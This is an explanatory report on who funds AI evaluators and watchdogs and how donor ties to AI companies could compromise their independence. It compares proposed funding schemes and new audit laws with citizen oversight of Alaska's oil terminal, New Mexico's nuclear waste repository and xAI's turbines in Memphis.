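METR and Transluce take no fees from the AI companies they assess. A few donors provide much of the funding for AI evaluators and watchdogs, and some of those donors have also invested in the companies being assessed.

### The main donors

METR got its first large grant through The Audacious Project, a group of donors based at TED, the conference organisation. In October 2024, the group committed about $38 million to a joint project of METR and RAND, an American research institute. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) puts METR's share at about $17 million. The group's members include the Gates Foundation, the Skoll Foundation and the philanthropist MacKenzie Scott, according to RAND (2024).

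METR has since raised much more. Its *Updates*, a list of its posts, mentions commitments of about $71 million in the six months before August 14, 2026. Some of these may run for several years, so the figure doesn't measure annual income.

METR's website says its funders include foundations such as the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation and Schmidt Sciences, individuals from the trading firm Jane Street, several pooled funds, and the AI Security Institute, the British government's evaluator. METR also earns a little from a contract with the European AI Office. In a disclosure quoted in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), it acknowledged that its access to unreleased models and its free tokens encourage it to maintain "a cordial relationship with AI companies".

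Redwood Research, which worked with METR at OpenAI, has had a less steady income. *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, an article in the newsletter Inside the Black Box, cites Redwood's tax filing to report that its revenue fell from $10 million in 2023 to $22,060 in 2024. Redwood still spent $2.9 million in 2024 and had $6.5 million in assets left, enough for about two more years at that rate. American charities often record a multi-year grant as revenue in the year the donor promises it, so recorded revenue can be very low the year after a large grant. The filing doesn't name Redwood's donors or show whether any deliberately stopped giving.

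Redwood has received a total of about $25 million from Open Philanthropy, which changed its name to Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Coefficient Giving mainly distributes the fortune of Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. According to the newsletter, it has directed an estimated $336 million to AI safety research since 2017, or 30% to 40% of all tracked funding in the field. These figures are uncertain because the same article later gives $336 million as the total for all causes since 2011, and the two claims can't both be right.

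Coefficient Giving also supports Epoch AI, a research institute that measures AI progress. The grants listed in Epoch AI's *Funders* total at least $34.6 million since March 2025, including $22.7 million in October 2026. METR's donor list doesn't mention Coefficient Giving, but METR relies on work that the foundation pays for. Mowshowitz notes that METR's November report on Anthropic measured the company's progress partly on the Epoch Capabilities Index. A flaw in that index would affect METR's findings too, despite its separate donors.

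Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, is another recurring donor. He is the main funder of SaferAI, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on their safety practices, and he backs the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose recommendations have led to funding for METR. He also led Anthropic's $124 million funding round in 2021. Moskovitz and Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google and co-founder of Schmidt Sciences, invested in the same round. METR refuses gifts from employees of the leading AI companies, but its published rule has no provision on investors in them.

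| Organisation | Known sources of money | Links to AI companies |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Foundations, individuals, pooled funds, the British institute and a European contract | Free tokens and access; some donors have invested in Anthropic |
| Redwood Research | About $25 million from Coefficient Giving over the years | Access for joint assessments with METR |
| Epoch AI | At least $34.6 million from Coefficient Giving since March 2025 | OpenAI and Google DeepMind are clients |
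| SaferAI | Mainly Jaan Tallinn | An Anthropic researcher is on its advisory board |
| Center for AI Safety | Nearly half its operating revenue in 2022 and 2023 from Coefficient Giving | — |
| Accenture | Its own business | Helps Anthropic sell AI tools to companies |

The British institute's support for METR creates a different difficulty. The institute tests AI models itself, so if METR thought the institute had done a test badly, METR would have to criticise one of its own donors.

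Accenture, the parent of the evaluator Faculty, is the clearest commercial case. According to NPR, the two companies' press releases about embedded evaluation did not mention the potential conflict with Accenture's other work for Anthropic. That work seems hard to reconcile with the AI Evaluator Forum's condition that an evaluator do no other significant business with the company it examines.

### Gifts from Anthropic's staff

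In January 2026, Anthropic's seven co-founders pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* estimates that this could come to $37.8 billion, based on reported shareholdings and the company's latest disclosed valuation. Other employees also own shares, which will be easier to sell if Anthropic lists on the stock market. Some critics fear that this money will become a main source of income for the bodies that oversee Anthropic. Their argument has four premises, some much better supported than others.

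There has to be a lot of money to give. There very likely will be, although pledged money has not yet been given and the amount will change with the share price.

A meaningful part of the $37.8 billion has to go to overseers. The pledge names no recipients, and the donors may prefer to spend most of the money on other causes. But even a small part would matter. Spending 1% of it on AI oversight over ten years would provide about $38 million a year. By the newsletter's figures, Coefficient Giving has spent about $37 million a year on AI safety research since 2017, which made it the field's dominant funder.

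The money also has to make its recipients easier on Anthropic, and nobody has shown that it does. Pollution auditors in Gujarat and credit rating agencies did flatter the clients who paid them, but those clients were buying a particular report, and a donor usually isn't. A more plausible danger is that donors choose recipients they agree with. People who work at Anthropic presumably think, on the whole, that the company should exist, so they may give generously to groups that test its models and very little to a group that wants it to stop training them. Over time, the first kind of group would grow and the second would struggle, even if no donor asked either to change what it writes.

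Finally, other donors have to be too few or too small to make up the difference. This is the weakest premise, at least for METR, the best-known evaluator, which now refuses gifts from AI companies' staff and doesn't seem short of money. Smaller groups have fewer possible funders. In May 2026, the founder of Coordinal Research, an AI safety project, wrote that the field had "effectively one big funder". Coefficient Giving had turned down his request for $1 million.

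A donor who doesn't want to influence anyone could still create a problem by keeping the shares. Suppose a foundation owns $1 billion of Anthropic stock and gives away 5% of its value each year, or $50 million. If an evaluator it funds publishes a finding that cuts the share price by 40%, the foundation's next round of grants shrinks to $30 million. Every overseer it supports would lose money because one of them reported a problem. Selling the shares before making the grants would remove this risk.

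### Replies to the argument

One reply is that Anthropic's employees are separate from the company. It can't order them to stop giving, and they don't all agree with its leaders. One former employee has publicly warned that AI models might kill all humans. Someone who knows the company from inside and thinks it is moving too fast has a strong reason to fund its critics. This is true of individual donors, but they all hold shares in Anthropic, so a law that sharply limited its business would probably make all of them poorer.

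Evaluators can also adopt rules about conflicts of interest. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, once described on the Effective Altruism Forum a policy of accepting donations from individual AI company employees as long as they weren't senior decision-makers and provided less than half of METR's funding. That limit was loose, because an evaluator that lost 49% of its income would have to dismiss much of its staff, so those donors would still have had great power over it. With a limit of 10%, losing their donations would have been much easier to survive.

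METR has since tightened the rule. METR's *Why donate?* says it can't accept donations made by employees of leading AI companies or at their direction. The ban on directed donations matters because rich donors often give through funds that they advise but no longer legally own. The rule could still let in some employee money, because METR accepts donations from pooled funds. If Anthropic employees gave to such a fund and its managers decided to support METR, the employees arguably would not have directed the gift. METR may have other safeguards against this. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* reports that SaferAI publishes no policy on conflicts of interest.

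The strongest reply is that an evaluator may have to choose between taking this money and closing. Evaluators need people whom AI companies would hire for far more. Barnes wrote that fundraising limited METR's recruiting, especially as pay at those companies rose sharply. NPR quotes Robin Bloomfield, who founded a British consultancy on the safety of complex systems, as saying that people with enough expertise will probably have had contact with the companies anyway.

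Whether an evaluator should accept money from Anthropic's staff probably depends on what the money is for. If it funds a new test for deceptive behaviour and the evaluator publishes the test, anyone with access to the model can run it to see whether it works. But if the money funds a judgement of whether Anthropic's safety precautions are adequate, readers have to rely on the evaluator. A lenient judgement could then do more harm than none, because it would reassure people who might otherwise have asked questions.

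### Where influence has already shown itself

So far there is no public example of a donor changing an evaluator's conclusions about an AI company. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Coefficient Giving, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and joined the company in January 2025. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* found no evidence that his job had affected Coefficient Giving's grants. SaferAI has consistently ranked Anthropic first among AI companies, which might look suspicious given SaferAI's funders, but it has also lowered Anthropic's score three times, to the equivalent of 1.7 out of 5.

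These cases are reassuring, but they are weak evidence about unpublished findings or unfunded groups. If donors do shape the field, they probably do it through those, and grants that were never made are hard to study. A better test would compare the growth of evaluators that recommend binding limits on AI companies with the growth of those that don't, after allowing for the quality of their work. No one has reported trying this.

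There is better evidence of influence through access. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California assemblymember, says evaluators have told her, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in" (Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*). The quote is second-hand and she doesn't name the evaluators, but it is close to an admission that some of them soften what they say.

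Companies can also limit a review by leaving little time for it. SecureBio disclosed that OpenAI agreed to give it five business days to evaluate the Astra model before the public release. According to a standard that several evaluators have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. SecureBio cut down its plans and then got only four days. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, another evaluator, told NPR that outsiders often get just 10 to 14 days' notice. Reviews done this quickly might miss something regardless of who funds the evaluator.

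### Who could cut off the money

Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) that evaluators need a viable business model. The main proposals differ in who could stop the money and who chooses the overseer:

| Source of money | Who chooses the overseer | Who could cut off the money |
|---|---|---|
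| Company fees | The company | The company, when the contract ends |
| Pooled levy | The managers of the fund | The companies together if the levy is voluntary, or lawmakers if it isn't |
| Government budget | Officials | Lawmakers or the executive |
| Irrevocable endowment | The first donor and then the trustees | Nobody, though its investments can lose value |
| Fees to licensed verifiers | The company, from an approved list | The company by switching, or the government by withdrawing the licence |

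Company fees have the advantage that they grow with the amount of work and that the companies that create the risk pay them. But they give a company the most direct way to punish an unwelcome finding, as they did for the factories in Gujarat.

Under a pooled levy, AI companies pay into a common fund instead of paying their own assessors directly. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, suggested that each leading company contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, so a company that spent $100 billion would owe $50 million. The fund would choose and pay the assessors and move them to a different company after a set period. Assessors could report interference through a protected channel. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists also favours pooling money from companies and governments, and Jefferson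 Public Radio says Anthropic has endorsed the idea.

This plan resembles the pool in Gujarat, but a government would probably have to make it compulsory. Koivula and Tlaie proposed that the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, bring the founding members together and provide the first money. But companies could leave a voluntary pool, and the threat to leave might be enough to make its managers cautious. A single pool would also give every assessor the same funder, which could lead them all to miss the same fault. Two funds with separate boards would make that less likely, as would setting aside part of the levy for groups that want to re-examine an earlier assessment.

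Government money frees an evaluator from relying on AI companies but exposes it to politics. Wallsten (2026) writes in *Building the Analytical Infrastructure for Governing Frontier AI Development* that the United States dismantled and repurposed its AI Safety Institute within two years. Its successor, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, lost its director in July 2026 after only three months, Transformer reported in *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls*. A draft bill released in June would give the centre $100 million a year, which is large for the field, but Congress could later cut it.

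A government may also want its AI companies to do well. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* says senior officials in the Trump administration have reportedly discussed taking shares in the major ones. If the government bought them, a federal evaluator would depend on a government that lost money whenever a bad finding lowered the share price. Japan's nuclear regulator was in a somewhat similar position before the Fukushima accident, since it belonged to a ministry that promoted nuclear power.

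Of these arrangements, only an irrevocable endowment prevents anyone from taking the money back. Wallsten proposed one for an AI policy research institute with about 14 scholars and a $12 million annual budget. If the institute spent 4% of its endowment each year, it would need $300 million. At the same rate, an evaluator that spent $50 million a year would need $1.25 billion, or just over 3% of what the Anthropic co-founders' pledge might be worth.

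Such a gift could turn the staff-donation problem into something fairly useful, as long as the donors sold the shares first, gave the cash all at once and let other people choose the trustees. But an endowed evaluator that grew lazy or fell out of touch could carry on for decades, because nobody could cut its budget, even for bad work. An evaluator would also need to see the companies' secret models, which Wallsten's institute wouldn't, and no endowment can guarantee that access.

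### Licensed private verifiers

The remaining proposal would have the government license private regulators to check AI companies. Gillian Hadfield, a professor at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, described a version of it in 2023. The government would set the results it wanted, such as a maximum level of some risk, and the regulators would compete to find good ways of achieving them. Each AI company would choose and pay a regulator, which could lose its licence if its clients failed to achieve those results.

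Andrew Freedman, who runs the nonprofit Fathom, has promoted a similar plan for "independent verification organizations". AI companies could choose whether to take part, and those that obtained a certificate would get some protection from lawsuits. Freedman argues that the plan would keep technical findings apart from political decisions, because elected officials would decide how much risk the public should accept and specialists would work out whether a company had stayed within that limit. The plan has some appeal, since legislators are badly placed to design tests for AI models and competing verifiers would have a reason to develop better ones. The protection from lawsuits would also give companies a reason to join.

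Scholl, in *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, thinks the plan would repeat the failure of the credit rating agencies. The agencies were also officially recognized, and their clients chose and paid them. He argues that leniency made business sense because any penalty was years away and too small to threaten the firm. He gives a more recent example: the accountants of FTX, the failed cryptocurrency exchange, paid a fine of just $745,000.

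As a hypothetical example, suppose a verifier earns an extra $5 million a year for ten years by being lenient, with a 20% chance that its leniency eventually causes a failure that people trace back to it. The fine would have to exceed $250 million to make leniency unprofitable on average. Few verifiers could pay that much, and raising a fine beyond the amount that would bankrupt a verifier would add little deterrence.

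Scholl adds that Fathom's version is weaker than Hadfield and Clark's, in which private regulators could impose meaningful penalties on a client. Fathom's verifier could do little except refuse the certificate, and would then probably lose the client. He also points out that an AI company's customers may not want strict checks. The buyer of a building wants it to meet the fire code because they could be hurt in a fire, but someone who buys an AI service bears only a small part of the harm if the model helps a stranger make a weapon.

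A government could assign AI verifiers at random and still make them compete, by paying the accurate ones more or giving the better ones more assignments. Scholl thinks random assignment would destroy the competition that is supposed to produce better tests, but in the second year of the Gujarat experiment, the researchers assigned auditors at random and still paid the accurate ones more. However, a government can measure accuracy only on narrow claims that someone else can check, so this competition would work least well for catastrophic risks, which the plan is mainly supposed to prevent.

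Scholl is less persuasive when he dismisses Freedman's separation of facts from politics. He observes that vaccines have come under political attack even though they are safe. That is true, but officials would find it harder to suppress an inconvenient result published by several verifiers than one that came only from a government office.

### What the new laws require

California has begun to build such a system. In September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on AI auditing. SB 813, by Senator Jerry McNerney, sets standards for independent verification organizations. AB 1405, by Bauer-Kahan, creates a public registry of AI auditors. The registry should make it easier to identify auditors, but the laws don't seem to have settled who should pay them. After Newsom signed the laws, Bauer-Kahan still warned that evaluators have contracts with the companies they evaluate, which can be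 a conflict of interest.

Newsom also asked a group of experts to advise him on two questions the laws left open: whether developers of the most powerful models should have to admit embedded evaluators, and whether the state should define an adequate audit. The group was due to report in November 2026 and doesn't seem to have published its advice yet.

Illinois lawmakers passed SB 315 earlier in the year. Its audits check whether an AI company follows its own safety framework, according to Transformer. Even a very independent auditor could therefore pass a company that promises to test for three dangers, does so, and ignores a fourth. The federal draft released in June went further, because its licensed verifiers would also have to judge whether the company's precautions were adequate and recommend changes if they weren't. But the draft would have barred states for three years from regulating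 how companies develop AI models, which could have prevented a state from passing stricter rules on auditors.

Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Jefferson Public Radio that organisations tend to do the minimum when they undergo an assessment only because the law demands it, and that assessors then find it harder to win support for deeper changes. Bauer-Kahan, by contrast, thinks strong requirements can stop companies from staging tests for show. They may be describing different companies. A legal duty may make a company that already wants to find its own faults more guarded, while one that would rather not know has little reason to allow an assessment unless the law requires one.

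## An oil port's citizens' council with guaranteed funding

The company that runs the oil terminal in Prince William Sound, on the coast of Alaska, has to fund a council of local residents to watch it, and has to keep paying for as long as oil flows. The money goes to an affected community, meaning the people who bear the harm if oversight fails, whereas most plans for funding AI evaluators would give it to experts.

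### How a third party changes the bargain

The best-known argument for giving such groups a formal role comes from the legal scholar Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite, who set out their version of tripartism in *Responsive regulation* (1992). They treated regulation as a game. The firm decides whether to comply or evade. The regulator decides whether to be flexible, giving the firm time and advice, or to enforce every rule to the letter. In this invented example, higher numbers are better:

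| | Regulator is flexible | Regulator is strict |
|---|---|---|
| Firm complies | Firm 3, regulator 3 | Firm 0, regulator 5 |
| Firm evades | Firm 5, regulator 0 | Firm 1, regulator 1 |

If a regulator and a firm meet only once, the firm does better by evading and the regulator does better by being strict, whatever the other does. Each then gets 1 point, when both could have had 3. But they usually meet many times. Suppose the regulator stays flexible until the firm evades and is strict from then on. By evading, the firm gains 2 points this year and loses 2 in every later year. Complying is therefore better for the firm if the relationship has more than a 50% chance of continuing each year.

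Cooperation between a regulator and a firm works best when the same people deal with each other often and the regulator has enough discretion to reward good behaviour. Those conditions also make it easier for the firm to capture or bribe the regulator. Governments can reduce that risk by rotating officials or limiting their discretion, but then they lose much of the cooperation.

Tripartism adds a public interest group, with the aim of keeping the cooperation while preventing the capture. The group gets all the information the regulator has, a seat at the negotiating table, and the same power as the regulator to take the firm to court. Suppose a firm can save $5 million by skipping maintenance, and an official will ignore this in return for favours worth $1 million, so both gain. Now suppose a public interest group has a 50% chance of discovering the problem and winning a court order that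 makes the firm do the maintenance and pay a $10 million penalty. On average, evading now costs the firm $2.5 million more than it saves, even before counting the favours. The official also has more reason to act, because it would be embarrassing if the group had to act instead.

The firm might try to capture the group as well. Ayres and Braithwaite proposed letting other groups compete for its seat. They also thought some capture was desirable. For example, the public benefits when an official ignores a pointless paperwork rule in exchange for a real safety improvement.

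An over-zealous group could also do harm. If it insists on strict enforcement even when the firm complies, the firm in the table gets 0 for complying and 1 for evading, so it has no reason to cooperate. Ayres and Braithwaite replied that competition for the seat should favour more reasonable groups, and that people who negotiate and share responsibility for the outcome tend to become more reasonable. This is plausible, but outsiders can struggle to tell whether a group has become more reasonable or just softer. *Self‐interest and responsive regulation* argues that Ayres and Braithwaite underestimated the many subtle ways interest groups exert influence. Ayres and Braithwaite's case was purely theoretical, and they left it to others to find out where it holds.

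### From a refusal to a contract

In 1987, a few people from Cordova, a small fishing town on Prince William Sound, asked the Alyeska Pipeline Service Company to set up a citizens' group to advise it on environmental issues. Alyeska, which runs the trans-Alaska pipeline and its Valdez terminal for its owners, a group of oil companies, listened to them but refused. This account comes from a 1993 article by three people from the present council. Steiner (1994), a marine adviser at the University of Alaska, attached the article to his *Proposal to establish a nationwide network of Regional Citizen Advisory Councils*.

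On March 24, 1989, the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in the sound and spilled 11 million gallons of crude oil. Alyeska's owners brought in a new president, who formed a citizens' committee to comment on the company's revised spill plan. According to the 1993 article, Alyeska's officials thought the public blamed them for more than their share, and hoped that better-informed residents would judge them more fairly.

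The residents wanted a committee that Alyeska could not dissolve. In December 1989 they incorporated as a nonprofit, then called the Regional Citizens Advisory Committee. They asked for funding and a way to verify that the company took their advice seriously. After six months of negotiations, Alyeska signed a contract in February 1990, accepting four conditions: complete independence, access to its facilities, guaranteed annual funding, and a term lasting as long as oil flows through the pipeline.

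The contract came before the Oil Pollution Act, which Congress passed that August. *Oil Pollution Act 1990*, a page by what is now the Prince William Sound Regional Citizens' Advisory Council (PWSRCAC), says many of the council's founders also promoted the Act's provisions on citizen involvement. To combat complacency, the Act provided for two citizens' councils in Alaska, this one and another at Cook Inlet. PWSRCAC's *About the Council* says Congress identified complacency as a root cause of the spill, but the law itself, in the U.S. Code's title on *Navigation and Navigable Waters*, says only that many people believed it was a contributing factor.

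### Who sits on the council

The council has 19 member organisations: seven cities, two boroughs, and groups that represent Alaska Native communities, commercial fishing, fish hatcheries, environmentalists, recreation and tourism. Each chooses its own director and can replace that person at any time. Federal and state agencies have seats but no votes. Five volunteer committees do much of the technical work, with help from paid staff and contractors.

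Under the Act's standard rules, the governor of Alaska would appoint many of the directors from lists of nominees. The council instead operates under a provision of the Act that lets Alyeska satisfy those rules by funding the group that already existed. The governor, whose officials help regulate the terminal, therefore does not choose who will criticise their work.

The mixture of members probably guards against the zeal that worried Ayres and Braithwaite. A fishing association has good reason to fear a spill, but Valdez also depends on the terminal for jobs and taxes. The same mixture could make the council slow to take a position that would cost the oil industry a lot of money.

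### A company that has to pay its critics

Alyeska paid $2 million a year at first and about $4.27 million in the council's 2025 financial year, according to PWSRCAC's *2025 Recertification Evaluation* (2025). Much of the increase is probably inflation. Alyeska and the council renegotiate the amount every three years. The residents monitoring xAI's data centre in Memphis have no such funding contract.

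If Alyeska stopped paying, the Act's standard rules would seem to apply again. Under those rules, government approval of the oil companies' spill plans lasts only while the citizens' council is funded. The companies need approved plans to operate, so ending the council's funding could also halt their operations.

PWSRCAC's *Contract between the Council and Alyeska* quotes a clause that denies Alyeska "any degree of control over the formation or operation of the corporation". But the contract limits what the council can spend Alyeska's money on, and the two have disputed those limits. In 2000, the council wanted to use the money to comment on a spill plan for the pipeline, but an arbitration panel ruled that the contract generally covered only the terminal and the tankers.

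The next dispute was over $25,000 for a study of how profitable Alaskan oil was, which the council hired Richard Fineberg to do. Alyeska objected that profits had nothing to do with the contract. The council replied that Alyeska kept giving economic reasons for its decisions, so the council was entitled to examine them. In May 2005, the council sued Alyeska. According to Nelson (2005), in *Prince William Sound RCAC sues Alyeska*, the council could have chosen private arbitration but wanted a public hearing. Alyeska said it accepted the council's right to do the study, but not with Alyeska's money. The contract forbids the council to spend that money on most lawsuits against Alyeska but makes an exception for disputes over the contract itself, so Alyeska would apparently have to pay for the council's case, as Nelson noted.

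The study, Fineberg's *The Profitability And Economic Viability Of Alaska North Slope And Associated Pipeline Operations* (2005), is on the council's website. The council can raise other money for work outside the contract, but Alyeska provides most of its income, so a narrow reading of the contract can keep the council from working on a subject. Alyeska can also audit the council's spending. A 2010 settlement of one such audit requires the council to review its own compliance with the contract every year, as PWSRCAC (2024) told its board.

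The government also has some influence over the council. The law requires the president to certify each year that the council represents its region and serves the Act's goals, and the Coast Guard now handles this. In its questionnaire, the Coast Guard asks how far the council is building "cooperation rather than confrontation with industry and government". The Coast Guard also oversees tanker traffic in the sound, so the council has to seek approval from an agency it may need to criticise.

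### What the council may see and do

The council has much of the information and access that Ayres and Braithwaite wanted, but almost none of the power. Alyeska gives it access to the terminal, tells it about every spill, and sends it one report on tanker schedules and another on available response vessels each morning. The council meets with Alyeska and the state's environmental regulator every month. It monitors spill drills, reviews spill plans and can commission its own research.

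But the council can only advise. It can't order a repair, fine anyone or stop a tanker. The Act also bars the councils it creates from suing over its oversight provisions, except to enforce contracts.

Under the Act's standard rules, federal agencies would have had to consult the council before making decisions about the terminal, and a joint body of industry and government would have had to explain in writing, within five days, why it had rejected a recommendation. Congress accepted the Alyeska contract in place of these rules. According to the 1993 article, agencies therefore didn't have to consult the council, although the Coast Guard had made the most notable effort to do so.

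Congress had modelled the councils on Sullom Voe, an oil terminal in Scotland's Shetland Islands that it described as widely considered the safest in Europe. But Shetland's council is an elected local government. A 1974 Act of Parliament made it the harbour authority and gave it control over the building of jetties and the places where pipelines come ashore, so it could refuse permission, whereas the Alaskan councils could only advise.

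### Tugs, buoys and fishing boats

The 1990 Act required two vessels to escort each single-hulled tanker through Prince William Sound. Over the next few years, the council and the oil industry argued about how capable the escorts had to be. In 1995 and 1996, the two sides oversaw a study of tanker risks with the state and the Coast Guard. The industry then stationed a rescue tug near the sound's exit to the ocean. When double-hulled tankers replaced the older ones, the council campaigned to keep the escorts, and Congress made them permanent in 2010.

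The council has no say over who provides the tugs. In 2016, Crowley Marine Services announced that its bid to continue the work had failed. Alaska Public Media's *Plan to replace tanker escort in Prince William Sound raises concerns* (2016) reports that Crowley had held at least part of the contract for more than 25 years. The head of the council, Donna Schantz, called the service a key safeguard against spills, but Alyeska still replaced Crowley.

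Loaded tankers may not leave the sound if winds exceed 45 knots or waves exceed 15 feet. The Coast Guard relies mainly on a buoy at Seal Rocks for these measurements, but the buoy barely worked for a year and a half from December 2023. The council helped draft a state resolution calling for repairs and lobbied Alaska's members of Congress. The buoy was working again by June 2025. The council also maintains its own buoys in the port at Valdez, though ice pushed one of them out of position in February 2025.

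Sometimes the council and Alyeska are on the same side. About 350 local vessels, many of them fishing boats, have contracts to help Alyeska clean up spills. In 2023, the Coast Guard said that the vessels towing spill equipment would need inspection certificates, which many could not get without modifications. The council joined Alyeska and others in seeking an exemption because it feared that the region would lose much of its cleanup fleet. But it was also arguing for less regulation of boats that its members may own.

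The council's research has found possible problems that the regulators' tests don't cover. Tankers arrive with oily water in their tanks, and the terminal treats it before releasing it into the sea. A 2023 study for the council suggested that one treatment step may turn some of the oil into oxygenated hydrocarbons. Nobody monitors or regulates these chemicals because the standard tests can't detect them. After a spill of about 1,400 gallons in April 2020, oil levels in local mussels had fallen by August, but researchers still found changes in the mussels' gene activity.

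### How much difference it makes

Most claims about the council's influence come from the council or people close to it. Steiner called the two Alaskan councils an "unequivocal success" in 1994, but he worked in Cordova and was arguing for similar councils across the country. Congress said in the Act that other major oil terminals should eventually have councils too, but it has never created any more.

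Prince William Sound hasn't had another spill on the scale of the Exxon Valdez. That doesn't show how much the council contributed, because such spills are rare anywhere, and double hulls, escorts and better traffic control would have reduced the risk even without the council.

There is better evidence that the council can get others to investigate. After current and former Alyeska employees brought their safety concerns to the council, it commissioned a report from the lawyer Billie Garde. The report, published in 2023, found unacceptable risks at the terminal. Alyeska responded with internal reviews, an outside audit and more training. Alaska's two senators asked the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, to examine how federal and state agencies were overseeing the pipeline and terminal. In June 2025, the office recommended that the agencies clarify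 their roles. The council welcomed the recommendation but thought the office had understated how much government monitoring had declined.

The employees could have gone to a regulator, but some may have trusted the council more because it could not discipline them and had no role in approving the terminal's operations. But the council has no power to protect a whistleblower from Alyeska. It says employees are still reporting safety concerns.

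### Nine years to test a liner

The terminal has 14 crude oil tanks surrounded by asphalt liners, which should keep oil out of the groundwater if a tank leaks. The liners are almost 50 years old and lie under three to five feet of gravel. Investigations between 2014 and 2017 found cracks and holes. In 2019, the council urged the state to make sure the liners would still hold spilled oil.

The council then paid for research into how to test the liners. An engineer found that electrical surveys could locate damage without digging up the gravel, and that Alyeska would need to test at least 20% of the liners to have confidence in the result. Alyeska tried the method in July 2024. In February 2025, the state gave it until July 2026 to begin the full inspection and until November 2028 to finish. In August 2025, Alyeska announced that it would flood the liners with water instead, so the council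 had to start reviewing a new method. Even if Alyeska meets the 2028 deadline, it will finish nine years after the council's recommendation.

The council has also had trouble getting information. A fire broke out near a crude oil tank in August 2023, and Alyeska investigated. The council asked both Alyeska and the state fire marshal for the report, but more than two years later it had received nothing. Alyeska said its findings should lead to changes that would prevent another fire, but the council can't check this without the report.

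Alyeska has been nearly as unhelpful about an accident in 2022, when snow and ice damaged or tore off vents on several tanks. The council estimated how much vapour had escaped. Alyeska said it disagreed with the estimate but, as of November 2025, had not said which parts it disputed.

Unlike a regulator, the council could not order the inspection sooner or demand the fire report, but it can keep asking in public because Alyeska can't cut off its funding for doing so.

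### New Mexico's nuclear waste reviewers

New Mexico once had a watchdog with more technical expertise but less secure funding. In 1978, the state set up the Environmental Evaluation Group to review the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant, a repository for waste from nuclear weapons work that the US Energy Department was planning in salt beds near Carlsbad. The group had its own scientists and engineers, took its own environmental measurements and published its findings. The Energy Department paid for the group that was reviewing it.

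The group influenced the repository's design. It pressed the department to deepen a test borehole. In 1981 the borehole struck brine under high pressure, and the department moved the planned disposal area away from it. The group also objected to a shipping container with only one layer of containment, and the department replaced it with one that had two.

The repository opened in 1999. Five years later, the Energy Department's funding ended and the group closed, with decades of waste disposal still to come. Its funding had depended on agreements that had to be renewed. To cut off the Alaskan council's funding, Alyeska would have to break its contract and risk losing approval for its spill plans. Members of the council's 19 organisations would probably also protest, whereas a small group of specialists may have fewer people to defend it.

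In February 2014, a truck caught fire in the repository. Nine days later, a drum of waste burst underground and released radioactive material, some of which reached the surface. Workers at Los Alamos, hundreds of miles away, had packed the drum with an organic cat litter that reacted with the waste. The repository's workers did not resume putting waste underground until January 2017.

Nobody has shown that closing the Environmental Evaluation Group contributed to either accident. Its staff might have questioned the rules for packing waste, but they could easily have missed a change of cat litter at another site. The state also still had some outside measurements. A university laboratory in Carlsbad, which also relied on Energy Department money, detected traces of plutonium and americium outside the plant.

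## Residents of Memphis and xAI's gas turbines

Alyeska has to pay a citizens' council to watch it. The people of Memphis, Tennessee, had no such arrangement when xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot, began running gas turbines near their homes, so they have relied on nonprofit lawyers, journalists and a federal law that lets private citizens sue polluters. Elon Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, bought xAI in early 2026, and xAI now goes by the name SpaceXAI.

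In June 2024, the Memphis chamber of commerce announced that xAI would build the world's largest supercomputer in the city. Local officials had been negotiating privately with the company for months. The data centre, later called Colossus 1, is in an industrial part of south Memphis near Boxtown, a historically Black neighbourhood. xAI brought in gas turbines to power it.

### Counting turbines from the air

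Residents noticed the turbines first, according to *Inside Memphis’ fight against xAI*, a timeline by the Southern Environmental Law Center, a nonprofit law firm that represents several local groups. In August 2024, the firm asked the Shelby County Health Department, which issues air permits, for any permits for the site, and the department had none. In January 2025, xAI applied for a permit for 15 turbines.

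That April, the law firm and SouthWings, an organisation that arranges flights, photographed the site from the air and counted 35 turbines. The mayor of Memphis, Paul Young, replied that xAI had told him it was running only 15. The firm and SouthWings flew over again with a thermal camera and found that 33 of the 35 turbines were giving off significant heat, according to the Southern Environmental Law Center's *Resistance to Elon Musk’s xAI facility in South Memphis gets stronger*.

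Anyone could use the pictures to check the mayor's number, though they couldn't show how hard each turbine was running. The health department could have made the same count by visiting the site.

Hundreds of people came to the department's public meeting on April 25, and everyone who commented opposed the permit. On June 17, the law firm notified xAI that the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, intended to sue. xAI then removed the 20 turbines that its application didn't cover. It may have had other reasons, since it was also paying for a new electricity substation.

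The department approved the other 15 turbines on July 2. According to the law firm, the department also took the position that companies need no permit for "temporary" turbines. The NAACP and a local group, Young, Gifted & Green, appealed. The county's air pollution board dismissed the appeals as moot in December, after a seven-hour hearing at which several board members expressed concern about the department's decisions.

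### Why the air studies disagree

The city of Memphis doesn't regulate air quality, but after heavy criticism it commissioned tests on June 13 and 16, 2025. Memphis Flyer reports that the contractor, EnSafe, and the laboratory, SGS Galson, found pollutant levels either too low to detect or well below safety thresholds. They took samples at a church, at a site in Whitehaven and at City Hall, which is downtown and well away from the turbines. The City of Memphis' *Area Air Monitoring Results* (2025) records that the City Hall equipment hung from a pole under an overhang from 8:43 a.m. to 7:10 p.m.

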